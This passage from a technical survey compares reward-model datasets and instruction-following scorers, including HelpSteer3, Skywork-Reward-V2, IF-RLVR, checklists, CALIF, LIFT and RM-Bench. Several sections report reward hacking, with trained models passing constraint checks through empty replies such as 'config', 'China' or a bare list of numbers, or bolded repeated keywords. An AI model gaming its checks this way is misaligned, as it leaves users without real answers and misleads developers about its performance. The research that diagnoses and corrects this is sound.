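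This filtering makes the labels look more certain than the judgements behind them. For the preference part of HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was 0.489 on the raw judgements, which they call moderate. Keeping the three closest judgements for each pair and dropping the pairs with the widest splits, about 10% of the total, raised it to 0.843. Removing ties, which made up 22% of the remaining pairs, raised it to 0.878.

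HelpSteer3's published agreement figure is 0.890, again calculated after removing outliers and wide splits. It measures how consistent the remaining labels are, not how often the 6,400 annotators would agree about a randomly chosen pair. HelpSteer2's figure before filtering suggests they would agree much less often.

There are still good reasons for the filter. A Bradley–Terry model trained on near-random labels fits noise, and a careless annotator shouldn't decide which response in a pair is preferred. But two careful annotators can also disagree because they value different things, and the rules don't distinguish this from disagreement caused by noise or carelessness.

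### What HelpSteer3 leaves out

NVIDIA first removed unsafe material with automatic and manual checks. Annotators then had to skip any remaining request that met one of these descriptions:

- It asks for unsafe content, such as illegal activity, hate speech, harassment or sexually explicit material.
- It asks for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice.
- It asks for copyrighted text word for word, such as song lyrics.
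- It contains real people's private information.
- It concerns the assistant itself, for example its licence or maximum output length.
- It needs something the models lacked, such as internet access, a file that isn't in the conversation, today's date, or the ability to handle images and sound.
- It needs knowledge of events after July 2024.
- It calls for a response of more than 2,000 words.
- It belongs with a different group of annotators, such as a programming task in the general part.

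These rules protect annotators and reduce legal risk, and few of the annotators could have judged medical advice well. But the rules also limit what a reward model can learn. HelpSteer3 is not intended to include comparisons between a careful and a reckless answer about chest pain, or between an assistant that refers a suicidal user to a crisis line and one that offers only general sympathy. It also lacks pairs in which the assistant admits in one response that it can't open a link and invents the article's contents in the other. Ordinary users would care a good deal about that last gap, though it has little to do with danger.

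A reward model will still score such responses, but it has to rely on its base model or on patterns in other kinds of pairs. These scores are sometimes accurate. NVIDIA's English model chose correctly in 90.4% of the safety comparisons in RM-Bench, another test of reward models, probably because it started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained to handle unsafe requests. NVIDIA reports no similar test for medical, legal or financial advice, so a developer in one of those fields would need to run one.

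### How Skywork-Reward-V2 chose its 26 million pairs

NVIDIA paid for new labels on a fairly small number of pairs. The Skywork team instead collected tens of millions of pairs that already had labels and tried to work out which labels to trust. Language models wrote the prompts, the responses or both in over 99% of the Skywork pairs. More than 95% are in English, and requests for information and programming tasks make up over 70%.

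The method has two stages. In the first, language models write notes on each pair. The notes give the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, which qualities a user would want in an answer, and a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators check and correct the notes, then decide which response is better. They must look up factual claims and have a language model run any code. Unlike NVIDIA's annotators, they may consult the best available language models, as long as they make the final judgement themselves.

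Liu and colleagues call the human-verified pairs "gold" and the pairs labelled by language models "silver". Starting from Skywork-Preference, they went through eight rounds of the following steps:

1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold ones.
2. Search the unverified pairs for ones that resemble those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Have several language models label the pairs found, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

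The second step uses a formula. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the correct choice on a gold pair. The number of similar pairs to retrieve, k, is:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5; otherwise k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

A gold pair that the model gets right with a probability of 0.9 adds one new pair. A pair it gets right with a probability of 0.6 adds four, and a pair it gets wrong adds eight, so each round concentrates on the model's weak spots. In the third step, the examples show the language models how people judged similar cases. The team asks each model several times, randomizing the order of the responses, and combines the answers across models so that no single model's bias decides the label.

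This stage produced about a million pairs. The paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000 for the number of human labels. It also reports that fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, which implies a total of about 80,000 to 120,000.

The second stage sorts the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. The best reward model from the first stage scores both responses. If the scores match the existing label, the pair can stay without new labelling; otherwise, language models decide with the help of gold examples. Another check uses a separate reward model trained only on gold pairs. A pair passes this check only if its original label matches the judgment of the gold model and that of either the language models or the best first-stage model. About five million pairs passed without new labelling.

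The filter kept 26 million pairs and rejected 14 million. Many of the rejected labels seem to have been backwards. When the team reversed them and added the pairs to the training data, the resulting experimental model scored higher on all seven benchmarks. In a random sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of the reversed labels.

Human labels accounted for much of the improvement. In a test of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, a version without human guidance scored 74.2, compared with 79.0 for the full method before any reversed labels were added.

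Human attention alone wasn't enough either. The team compared three ways of working, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

| What annotators had | Resulting score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the notes | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and language models | 74.2 |

So the gain came from people who had time, guidance and tools. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70, so the method may be affordable on a small budget. However, annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial cases and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the method favours pairs with a clear right answer, and the benchmarks mostly contain such pairs too.

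The method also makes it hard to say what SynPref-40M counts as a better response, because this can change from pair to pair, depending on a guideline that a language model wrote. HelpSteer3, by comparison, has one set of guidelines, which a developer can read and disagree with. People who checked a sample of 500 rated SynPref-40M's guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average, so most were sensible. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that judging by preset criteria may miss minority preferences. The second stage then extends those judgements to millions of pairs that no one on the team has read.

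### What happens when datasets are mixed

A reward model trained on merged datasets is trained on a mix of their targets. Dong and colleagues describe the RLHFlow project, which trained a reward model on ten datasets totaling about 849,000 pairs. Lengths in the table are average token counts.

| Dataset | Basis for the choice | Pairs | Share | Chosen length | Rejected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
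| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 ratings on four aspects | 340,000 | 40.1% | 280 | 211 |
| UltraInteract | Correct or incorrect reasoning | 162,000 | 19.1% | 397 | 417 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers' choices | 115,000 | 13.6% | 82 | 74 |
| SHP | Reddit votes | 93,000 | 11.0% | 174 | 89 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 ratings of code | 50,000 | 5.9% | 428 | 401 |
| HelpSteer | Human ratings | 37,000 | 4.4% | 116 | 89 |
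| PKU-SafeRLHF | Expert judgements of helpfulness and safety | 27,000 | 3.2% | 70 | 75 |
| Capybara | GPT-4 judgements of conversations | 15,000 | 1.7% | 348 | 402 |
| OpenOrca | GPT-4 judgements | 7,000 | 0.8% | 165 | 261 |
| Argilla-Math | GPT-4 judgements of mathematics | 2,000 | 0.3% | 277 | 265 |

People supplied about a third of these labels, and OpenAI's models supplied the rest. The loss function doesn't depend on where a label came from, so training pushes down the score of a rejected response whether it is a wrong proof or an unpopular Reddit comment.

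UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, which allow up to six pairs, while HH-RLHF has almost exactly one pair per prompt. As a result, UltraFeedback supplies 19% of the mixture's prompts but 40% of its pairs, and HH-RLHF supplies 34% of the prompts but 14% of the pairs. These shares don't reflect anyone's view of which target matters most. If each prompt counted equally, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers would have more influence than UltraFeedback's four-part GPT-4 ratings. A developer who wants a particular balance has to set it deliberately, for instance by sampling fewer pairs per prompt.

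Sources can differ in whether they favour longer or shorter responses. In SHP, the chosen comment is about twice as long as the rejected one, while in OpenOrca the chosen response is more than a third shorter. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) describe such patterns as shortcuts. If chosen responses tend to be longer, or to agree with the user, a reward model can lower its loss by favouring length or agreement without learning what made the responses good.

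Mixing datasets might weaken a shortcut, such as favoring longer responses, by adding examples that contradict it. Dong and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.06 between length and score in their reward model, compared with 0.19 in UltraRM-13B, which was trained on a narrower mixture. They think the datasets with shorter chosen responses in their mixture may be part of the reason. The two reward models also have different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

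### Many leaders, few sources

Open reward models vary less than one would expect from their number, because developers reuse each other's data and models. RewardBench's public ranking listed 166 reward models, most of them with open weights, when Liu and colleagues examined it. Of the top 20, 16 either used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. Most of the top models belonged to the first Skywork-Reward series or derived from it. The researchers concluded that open preference data and reward models had improved little since that series appeared in September 2024. They had an interest in this conclusion because they were about to release the successor to that series, but the models' shared origins are documented.

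This overlap limits what a developer can learn by consulting several scorers. If two reward models are trained on the same data, they may agree only because they repeat the same mistakes. The Skywork team had this problem when it used two of its older models to filter pairs. People agreed with 69% of the labels that the smaller model kept, 72% of those that the larger one kept, and 71% when both were used together, which was no better than using the larger model alone.

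## Scorers built to check whether instructions were followed

Datasets for general helpfulness depend on someone preferring one response to another. An instruction-following scorer can get much of its signal from the instruction itself, because a request for three paragraphs defines what counts as success, and a program can check whether the response meets it. Requirements about tone or content take more judgement, so developers check them with trained models or LLM judges.

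### Rewards from programs

The simplest of these scorers is a verifier function, which has no learned weights. Pyatkin and colleagues used verifier functions in a training method they call IF-RLVR (instruction following through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They took instructions from a public training set and added one or more constraints to each, up to six in some runs. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, a set of 29 types they wrote for training. Neither set overlaps with the 58 types in their benchmark, IFBench, which therefore tests whether a model can follow constraints it hasn't practised.

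A program checks each constraint and returns v = 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

With equal weights, this ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order as the constraint score described earlier. The policy model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the training algorithm, GRPO, makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Nobody has to compare responses, and a developer can generate as many new prompts as training needs.

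This training raised the IFBench score of the eight-billion-parameter model discussed earlier from 25.5 to 44.6. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Drawing numbers, such as sentence limits, from a wider range than the test uses worked at least as well as matching the test's range.

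Verifier functions can also label preference pairs. Pyatkin and colleagues paired responses that met every constraint with responses that broke at least one, then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. With the same prompts and starting model, DPO scored 79.7 on IFEval and GRPO scored 89.7. The scores on IFBench were much closer, at 29.3 for DPO and 30.6 for GRPO. Good pairs were hard to find because the five models used met every constraint on only 6% to 26% of the prompts, and over half of those successes came from prompts with a single constraint.

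The weakness of IF-RLVR is that its program checks only constraints such as length and required words. One training prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requires the answer to have at least 972 words, contain "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", mention "interview" five times and highlight six sections. An overtrained model repeated the required words in bold, over and over, and did no calculation.

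To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added an open reward model trained on general preferences. If V is the verifier reward and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. Suppose a prompt has three constraints worth one point each. A poor response that meets all three gets 2.5, while a good response that meets two gets 3, so quality can outweigh one missed constraint. With a single constraint, a poor response that passes still scores higher than an excellent one that fails, 0.5 to 0.

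| Training of the 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier rewards only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward recovered most of the lost chat quality but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Some of that shortfall may come from shorter training, since the mixed run lasted 1,100 steps and a typical run lasts about 2,000. The fixed threshold may also be a weakness, because a score of 7 may be easy to reach on one prompt and nearly impossible on another.

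### Reward models that judge one constraint at a time

Programs can't tell whether a reply sounds formal or stays in character. Researchers often call such requirements soft constraints, as opposed to hard constraints, which a program can check. Ren, He and colleagues trained a reward model to judge soft constraints without human labels in *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025), and extended the work to more models in *Instructions are all you need* (2025).

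The researchers collected 3,000 instructions, added up to five constraints to each, one at a time, and had a model respond after each addition. If the second constraint asks for a formal tone, the response to the two-constraint version becomes a positive example of formal tone, and the response to the one-constraint version, written without that request, becomes a negative example.

The reward model reads one response and one constraint and outputs f, the probability that the response meets the constraint. For each pair of examples, the loss is:

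loss = −log f(response written with the constraint) − log(1 − f(response written without it))

When the correct answers are yes and then no, predicting yes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 gives a loss of 0.33, while predicting it with 0.6 both times gives 1.43. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss ties each score to a yes or a no, so a developer can average the scores for different constraints.

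Some of the automatic labels must be wrong, since a model may write formally without being asked to, or fail to when asked. Three annotators ranked the responses to 50 instructions, and their rankings matched the assumed order with a Kendall's tau of 0.94. This checks the order of whole responses rather than the individual yes-or-no labels. In a more direct test in the follow-up paper, training on manual labels did not significantly improve accuracy over training on the automatic ones.

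During reinforcement learning, verifier functions score the hard constraints, the reward model scores the soft ones, and the policy model receives the average score as its reward. Ren and colleagues compared their reward model with a Bradley–Terry model of the same size and with QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model used as an LLM judge. In each of 100 groups, the scorers ranked responses that met different numbers of constraints. Half the groups had four constraints and half had five. The last three columns of the table show how a seven-billion-parameter policy model did on instruction-following tests after training with each scorer.

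| Scorer | Tau, four constraints | Tau, five constraints | Seconds per group of five | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | – | – | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| Bradley–Terry, 7B | 0.593 | 0.488 | 0.4 | 65.6 | 40.0 | 39.4 |
| Constraint-level, 7B | 0.627 | 0.612 | 0.3 | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |
| QwQ-32B, one constraint at a time | 0.780 | 0.748 | 37.1 | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |

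The constraint-level model's advantage over Bradley–Terry is slight with four constraints and large with five. With only 50 groups in each setting, the smaller gap could be due to chance. The test also suits a constraint-level scorer, because the correct ranking depends on how many constraints each response meets. The results for the trained policy are more persuasive. Training with the Bradley–Terry model lowered the policy's FollowBench score, while training with the constraint-level model raised it by 7.4 points. The large judge did better still but was more than 100 times slower.

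But the learned model can't replace the programs. When Ren and colleagues removed the verifier functions and used the reward model to check every constraint, the policy's IFEval score fell from 71.7 to 67.5. Its score on Collie, a test of constrained writing, fell from 27.0 to 20.1, below the 25.2 it scored before this training.

### Checklists written for each instruction

A checklist can cover the whole request, including its content. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes how to generate checklists automatically and train language models on them. The researchers used 130,000 instructions from WildChat, which also supplied prompts for HelpSteer3.

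A language model that was simply asked to turn an instruction into a checklist tended to restate the instruction. The researchers got better results by first having four small models answer the instruction, with varying success. A 72-billion-parameter model then listed the ways a response could fail, turned them into yes/no questions and rated the importance of each from 0 to 100.

In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of the response the user wanted instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added the same requirement to every checklist and gave it the maximum importance. To meet it, a response must directly address the request, without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone.

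Training then takes these steps:

1. The policy model writes two responses to each instruction.
2. The 72-billion-parameter model grades each response on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the grades are averaged.
3. If a program can check the item exactly, its result (0 or 100) is averaged with the judge's grade.
4. The average of the item scores, weighted by importance, becomes the response's score.
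5. The 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item become preference pairs for DPO.

In one example, a user requests a sentence containing the word "dense". One item checks whether the word appears (importance 100), and another checks whether the sentence is coherent and grammatical (importance 75). If the judge gives 90 for the first item and the program gives 100, the item scores the average, 95. If the judge gives 60 for the second, the response's score is (95 × 100 + 60 × 75) / 175 = 80.

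The researchers compared this with training on pairs chosen by two open reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. They also tried the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. All the methods started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used WildChat instructions. In the table, the FollowBench scores show how often a response met all its constraints. The second-to-last row adjusts for style, and the last row adjusts for length.

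| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge, no checklist | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| IFEval, loose | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

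The paper's title is broader than these results support. Checklists did best on the three tests of constraints, though the strict IFEval score barely changed. Skywork's reward model did best on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which measure general chat quality, and its lead on AlpacaEval was wider without the length adjustment (44.8 against 36.2).

The comparison with the plain judge best isolates the effect of the checklist, because the judge and the number of grades were the same. In one example, the prompt asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" One response was correct, and another mixed garbled phrases from several languages. The plain judge gave both 100. With a checklist, the same judge gave the correct response 95.2 and the other 0. The program that checked for Spanish passed both, so the difference in scores came from the judge.

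Checklist scores were less accurate than the two reward models on most of RewardBench. On its safety comparisons, checklist scores were correct 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork's model. The method also takes a lot of compute. Grading each item 25 times took 92 hours on eight H100 processors. Grading each item five times took 40 hours and preserved most of the benefit, but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

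### Requiring every item to pass

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is Amazon's published recipe for turning an open base model into an assistant. One of its eight training stages covers instruction following. In that stage, a response earns a reward only if it satisfies every item on its rubric, whereas a weighted average would give partial credit.

The training set contains 14,000 single prompts, each with two to six constraints that programs can check. Another 13,000 examples are conversations, which average 6.1 turns and 2.7 rubric items each. A language model played the user and tried to make the assistant fail, for instance by revising earlier requirements or adding distractions. An LLM judge checks rubric items such as whether the assistant avoided recommending shellfish to a user who had mentioned an allergy several turns earlier.

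An all-or-nothing reward prevents a response from making up for one missed requirement by doing well elsewhere, but it can leave a model with little to learn from. If a model meets each of six constraints 80% of the time, independently, it meets all six only 26% of the time. Chang and colleagues removed prompts that their larger teacher model failed in all four attempts and prompts that the policy model passed more than 80% of the time.

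They also restricted rubrics to what a response must do. When they included desirable extras, with about ten items per prompt, the policy model wrote long, repetitive responses to cover as many items as possible. With only necessary items, its responses became shorter during training.

This stage raised the IFBench score from 63.8 to 77.8. The score on AdvancedIF, which uses rubrics written by experts, rose from 45.5 to 62.9, and the score on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, rose from 31.1 to 55.8. Results in science and mathematics changed little. Chang and colleagues saw no serious reward hacking, meaning high rewards for behaviour the developer didn't want. They think the judge gave the model little opportunity for it because the model could already follow instructions fairly well. But the tests they report for this stage don't rate overall answer quality, where Pyatkin and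 colleagues found the problem.

### Passing every check without answering

The main objection to scoring constraints is that a response can meet all of them and still fail to answer the question. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found such responses from both frontier models and small research models. They split each IFBench prompt into the request and the added constraints. Programs checked the constraints, and three LLM judges rated from 1 to 10 how well the response answered the request.

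Models with higher constraint scores tended to have lower quality ratings. All the models tested did well on the requests alone, but adding constraints reduced quality most for the models that met them most often. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 for quality without constraints. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality. Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that compares AI models, measures instruction following with IFBench's constraint scores alone, so it would count this reply as a success.

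The pattern across models doesn't prove reward hacking, though. Some constraints, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, make a good answer almost impossible. A model that ignores such a constraint can write a better answer, so some trade-off between the two scores would appear even without reward hacking. This doesn't account for the reply with five numbers, because a full explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers.

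Comparisons before and after training provide stronger evidence. Yoon and colleagues examined three pairs of models from the open OLMo 3 family. In each pair, the version with further reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards met more constraints but gave worse answers. That training also covered other tasks, so they ran IF-RLVR themselves on five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where the original model had already met the constraints. Better answers that met the constraints were possible on those prompts, because the original model had given them.

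For example, one task was to explain what a Python function did without using any word more than five times. The original model passed with a short paragraph of explanation. After IF-RLVR training, it also passed by answering only "config".

### Rewarding answers that fit the request

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy called CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following). It starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and a response y:

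log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best. A verifier reward stands in for the first term on the right, which is high when the response meets the constraints. The verifier reward leaves out the second term, which measures how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without constraints. That term is low for the answer "config" because it is an unlikely reply to a request for an explanation.

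CALIF estimates that missing term with a frozen copy of the starting model, which reinforcement learning already uses to limit drift. The copy receives the request without its constraints and assigns a probability to each token of the response. The response's likelihood score, ℓ, is the average logarithm of those probabilities.

Before training, the starting model also writes one response with the constraints and one without. Their likelihood scores set a lower bound, ℓ₀, and an upper bound, ℓ₁. If ℓ₀ is no higher than ℓ₁, the reward for a new response depends on where its score falls:

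- Below ℓ₀, it gets the verifier reward.
- From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁, it gets the verifier reward plus a bonus of 0.1, provided it met at least one constraint.
- Above ℓ₁, it gets nothing.

If the bounds are −2 and −1, a response that meets its only constraint earns 1 for a likelihood score of −3, 1.1 for a score of −1.5, and 0 for a score of −0.5.

Very likely responses are penalized because language models assign high probability to repetition. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded likelihood in one small model, its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Without the lower bound, quality fell to 2.16, the same as with verifier rewards alone.

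| Average over five configurations | Constraint score (0–100) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved quality but achieved less than half of IF-RLVR's improvement on constraints. Some of the difference is passes like "config", which a developer wouldn't want. On three other benchmarks, whose rubrics also cover content, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons and IF-RLVR in 14.

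A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't work as well as CALIF. With a penalty strong enough to restore quality, training raised the smallest model's constraint score from 22.22 to 23.00. CALIF raised it to 28.78 with about the same quality.

CALIF needs no extra judge or reward model, but it assumes that the starting model already answers the request well. A false statement can be just as likely as a true one, so the bonus preserves existing quality but doesn't check whether an answer is correct.

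### Making the content part of the checklist

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) changes the task instead. Its prompts ask for a document on a topic, usually with an outline, and attach constraints to particular sections. In one example about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the event back to its first official tournament. Programs check the language and count the uses of "tournament", and an LLM judge checks the content. Each check applies only to the relevant section.

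The score, which also serves as the training reward, is:

score = 0.1 × share of outline checks passed + 0.9 × share of all other checks passed

Goldstein and colleagues write that a response with no meaningful content would score close to zero even if it met the formatting constraints. Their formula doesn't guarantee this, because language and word-count checks count toward the same 90% of the score as content checks. If half of those checks concern content, a response could fail every content check and still score 0.55, which is much less than the full marks it would get from a program that checks only form.

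They trained Qwen2.5-7B on their own data, LIFT-Train, and separately on IFTrain. The scores below are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Training on each dataset mainly improved scores on the benchmark built like it. LIFT-Train's gains were less than one point on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which resemble neither dataset, so the results offer little evidence that it improves instruction following in general.

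The evidence that LIFT-Train prevents reward hacking is much stronger. With IFTrain, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and a score of at least 0.8. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model wrote only "China" and received full marks. With LIFT-Train, no answers were both that short and that highly rated.

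Long documents leave less room for one-word answers, so the type of task could explain part of the difference. Goldstein and colleagues therefore trained on a version of LIFT without outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's. Answers didn't collapse with that version either, although its topics still differed from IFTrain's.

Attaching requirements to sections also makes judging easier. The researchers compared their judge with human labels on 305 cases, using an F1 score averaged over passes and fails, where 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.54 when it saw the whole document and 0.73 when it saw only the relevant part. Even then, it accepted 45 of the 78 responses that people marked as failures. With longer training, a policy model could learn to exploit that leniency.

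### A label for each requirement

Data from all these methods can include a separate label for each requirement, which overall preference pairs usually lack. A preference pair may show that the second document about ice hockey was better. LIFT's records also show whether the document's history section was in German, used the word "tournament" often enough and covered the event's origins. HelpSteer3's annotators may mention such details in their written reasons, but a developer would have to extract them from free text.

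These labels let a developer change the target without collecting new judgements. The developer can combine the same results into an average, a weighted average or an all-or-nothing reward, or select pairs in which only one requirement differs. The checklist method, however, combines its item scores before training, so the final preference pairs are not enough for a developer who wants to reuse those scores.

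## What changes in a reward model when only its training data changes

Two public reward models usually differ in both their training data and their base model, so comparing their scores can't show whether the data or the base model caused a difference. Researchers can isolate the effect of the data by training several reward models from the same base model, each on different preference comparisons. NVIDIA did this with parts of HelpSteer3 and evaluated the results mainly on RM-Bench, which separates an answer's content from its length and formatting.

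### How RM-Bench pairs answers

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 1,300 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger writer. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o add factual errors to its own correct answers, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and used answer keys and unit tests to find a correct one and an incorrect one. The safety prompts include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the correct answer is to help and the incorrect one is to refuse.

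The errors can be as small as one word. In one example, the correct answer states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". An open reward model with eight billion parameters scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

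GPT-4o also wrote each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
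| **Correct answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A bias towards long, formatted answers raises a reward model's score on easy comparisons and lowers it on hard ones, so a wide gap between the two scores is a sign of that bias. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024, and the best averaged 70.1% overall but 46.6% on hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing. A bias towards length can also lower a model's score on normal comparisons, because answers in the same style still differ in length. In chat, the detailed wrong answers averaged 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351.

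### One base model, several parts of HelpSteer3

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA started all its Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It trained an English model on the general, science and code parts of the dataset, and a multilingual model on the remaining 8,000 or so pairs. The main difference was the data, but NVIDIA also tuned the learning rate and number of training steps separately for each model.

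| Correct answer | Wrong answer | English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Concise | Detailed | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Concise | Detailed, Markdown | 54.9% | 76.7% |
| Detailed | Detailed | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Detailed | Detailed, Markdown | 75.8% | 79.8% |

When both answers had the same style, the two models were almost equally good at finding the error. When only the wrong answer was made longer, the English model did 24.8 points worse and the multilingual model 6.4 points worse. Adding Markdown to a wrong answer that was already detailed had a smaller effect on both.

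The most likely cause is a difference in the training pairs. Annotators chose longer answers more often in some parts of the dataset than in others, and models that were each trained on only one part show a similar pattern.

| Training data | Pairs | Extra length of chosen answers | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 3.6% | 86.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| General | 18,638 | 8.7% | 90.4 | 67.5 | 22.9 |
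| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 10.6% | 90.6 | 70.1 | 20.5 |
| Code | 8,857 | 19.4% | 94.0 | 52.2 | 41.8 |

The number of pairs doesn't explain the gaps, since the code part is about as large as the multilingual part. But there are only four datasets, and they also differ in subject, annotators and strength of preference. Formatting fits the explanation less well than length does. In the multilingual part, chosen answers had 263% more headings than rejected ones, the largest difference in any part, yet Markdown in the wrong answer misled the multilingual model less. RM-Bench's prompts are in English, so preferences learned from Chinese or Korean answers may have carried over only weakly.

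The code-only model had the largest gap and was poor even at judging code. It got 65.5% of RM-Bench's code comparisons right, while the model trained only on science and mathematics got 68.5%. NVIDIA attributes this to its annotators also considering comments and style, while the benchmark counts only whether a program works. But chosen answers in the code data were much longer than rejected ones, so the model may have learned to reward length as well as good comments.

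A model trained on all parts of the dataset together scored lower than both the English model and the multilingual model on two benchmarks. On RM-Bench, it scored 78.5%, compared with 79.9% for the English model and 82.4% for the multilingual one. On JudgeBench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, it scored 68.9%, compared with 73.7% for the English model and 69.4% for the multilingual one.

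### What policy models learned from these scorers

NVIDIA then used the English and multilingual reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. For comparison, it also used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, its earlier reward model trained on HelpSteer2. Arena-Hard and WildBench use language models to grade the quality of chat responses to difficult user requests.

| Reward model used | Its RM-Bench score | Policy's Arena-Hard score | Policy's WildBench score | Characters per answer on Arena-Hard |
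|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.4 | 52.5 | 3,020 |
| English | 79.9 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 10,203 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 2,946 |
| Nemotron, trained on HelpSteer2 | 70.7 | 80.7 | 58.9 | 3,558 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the smallest gains. The one with the worst came second on both chat tests.

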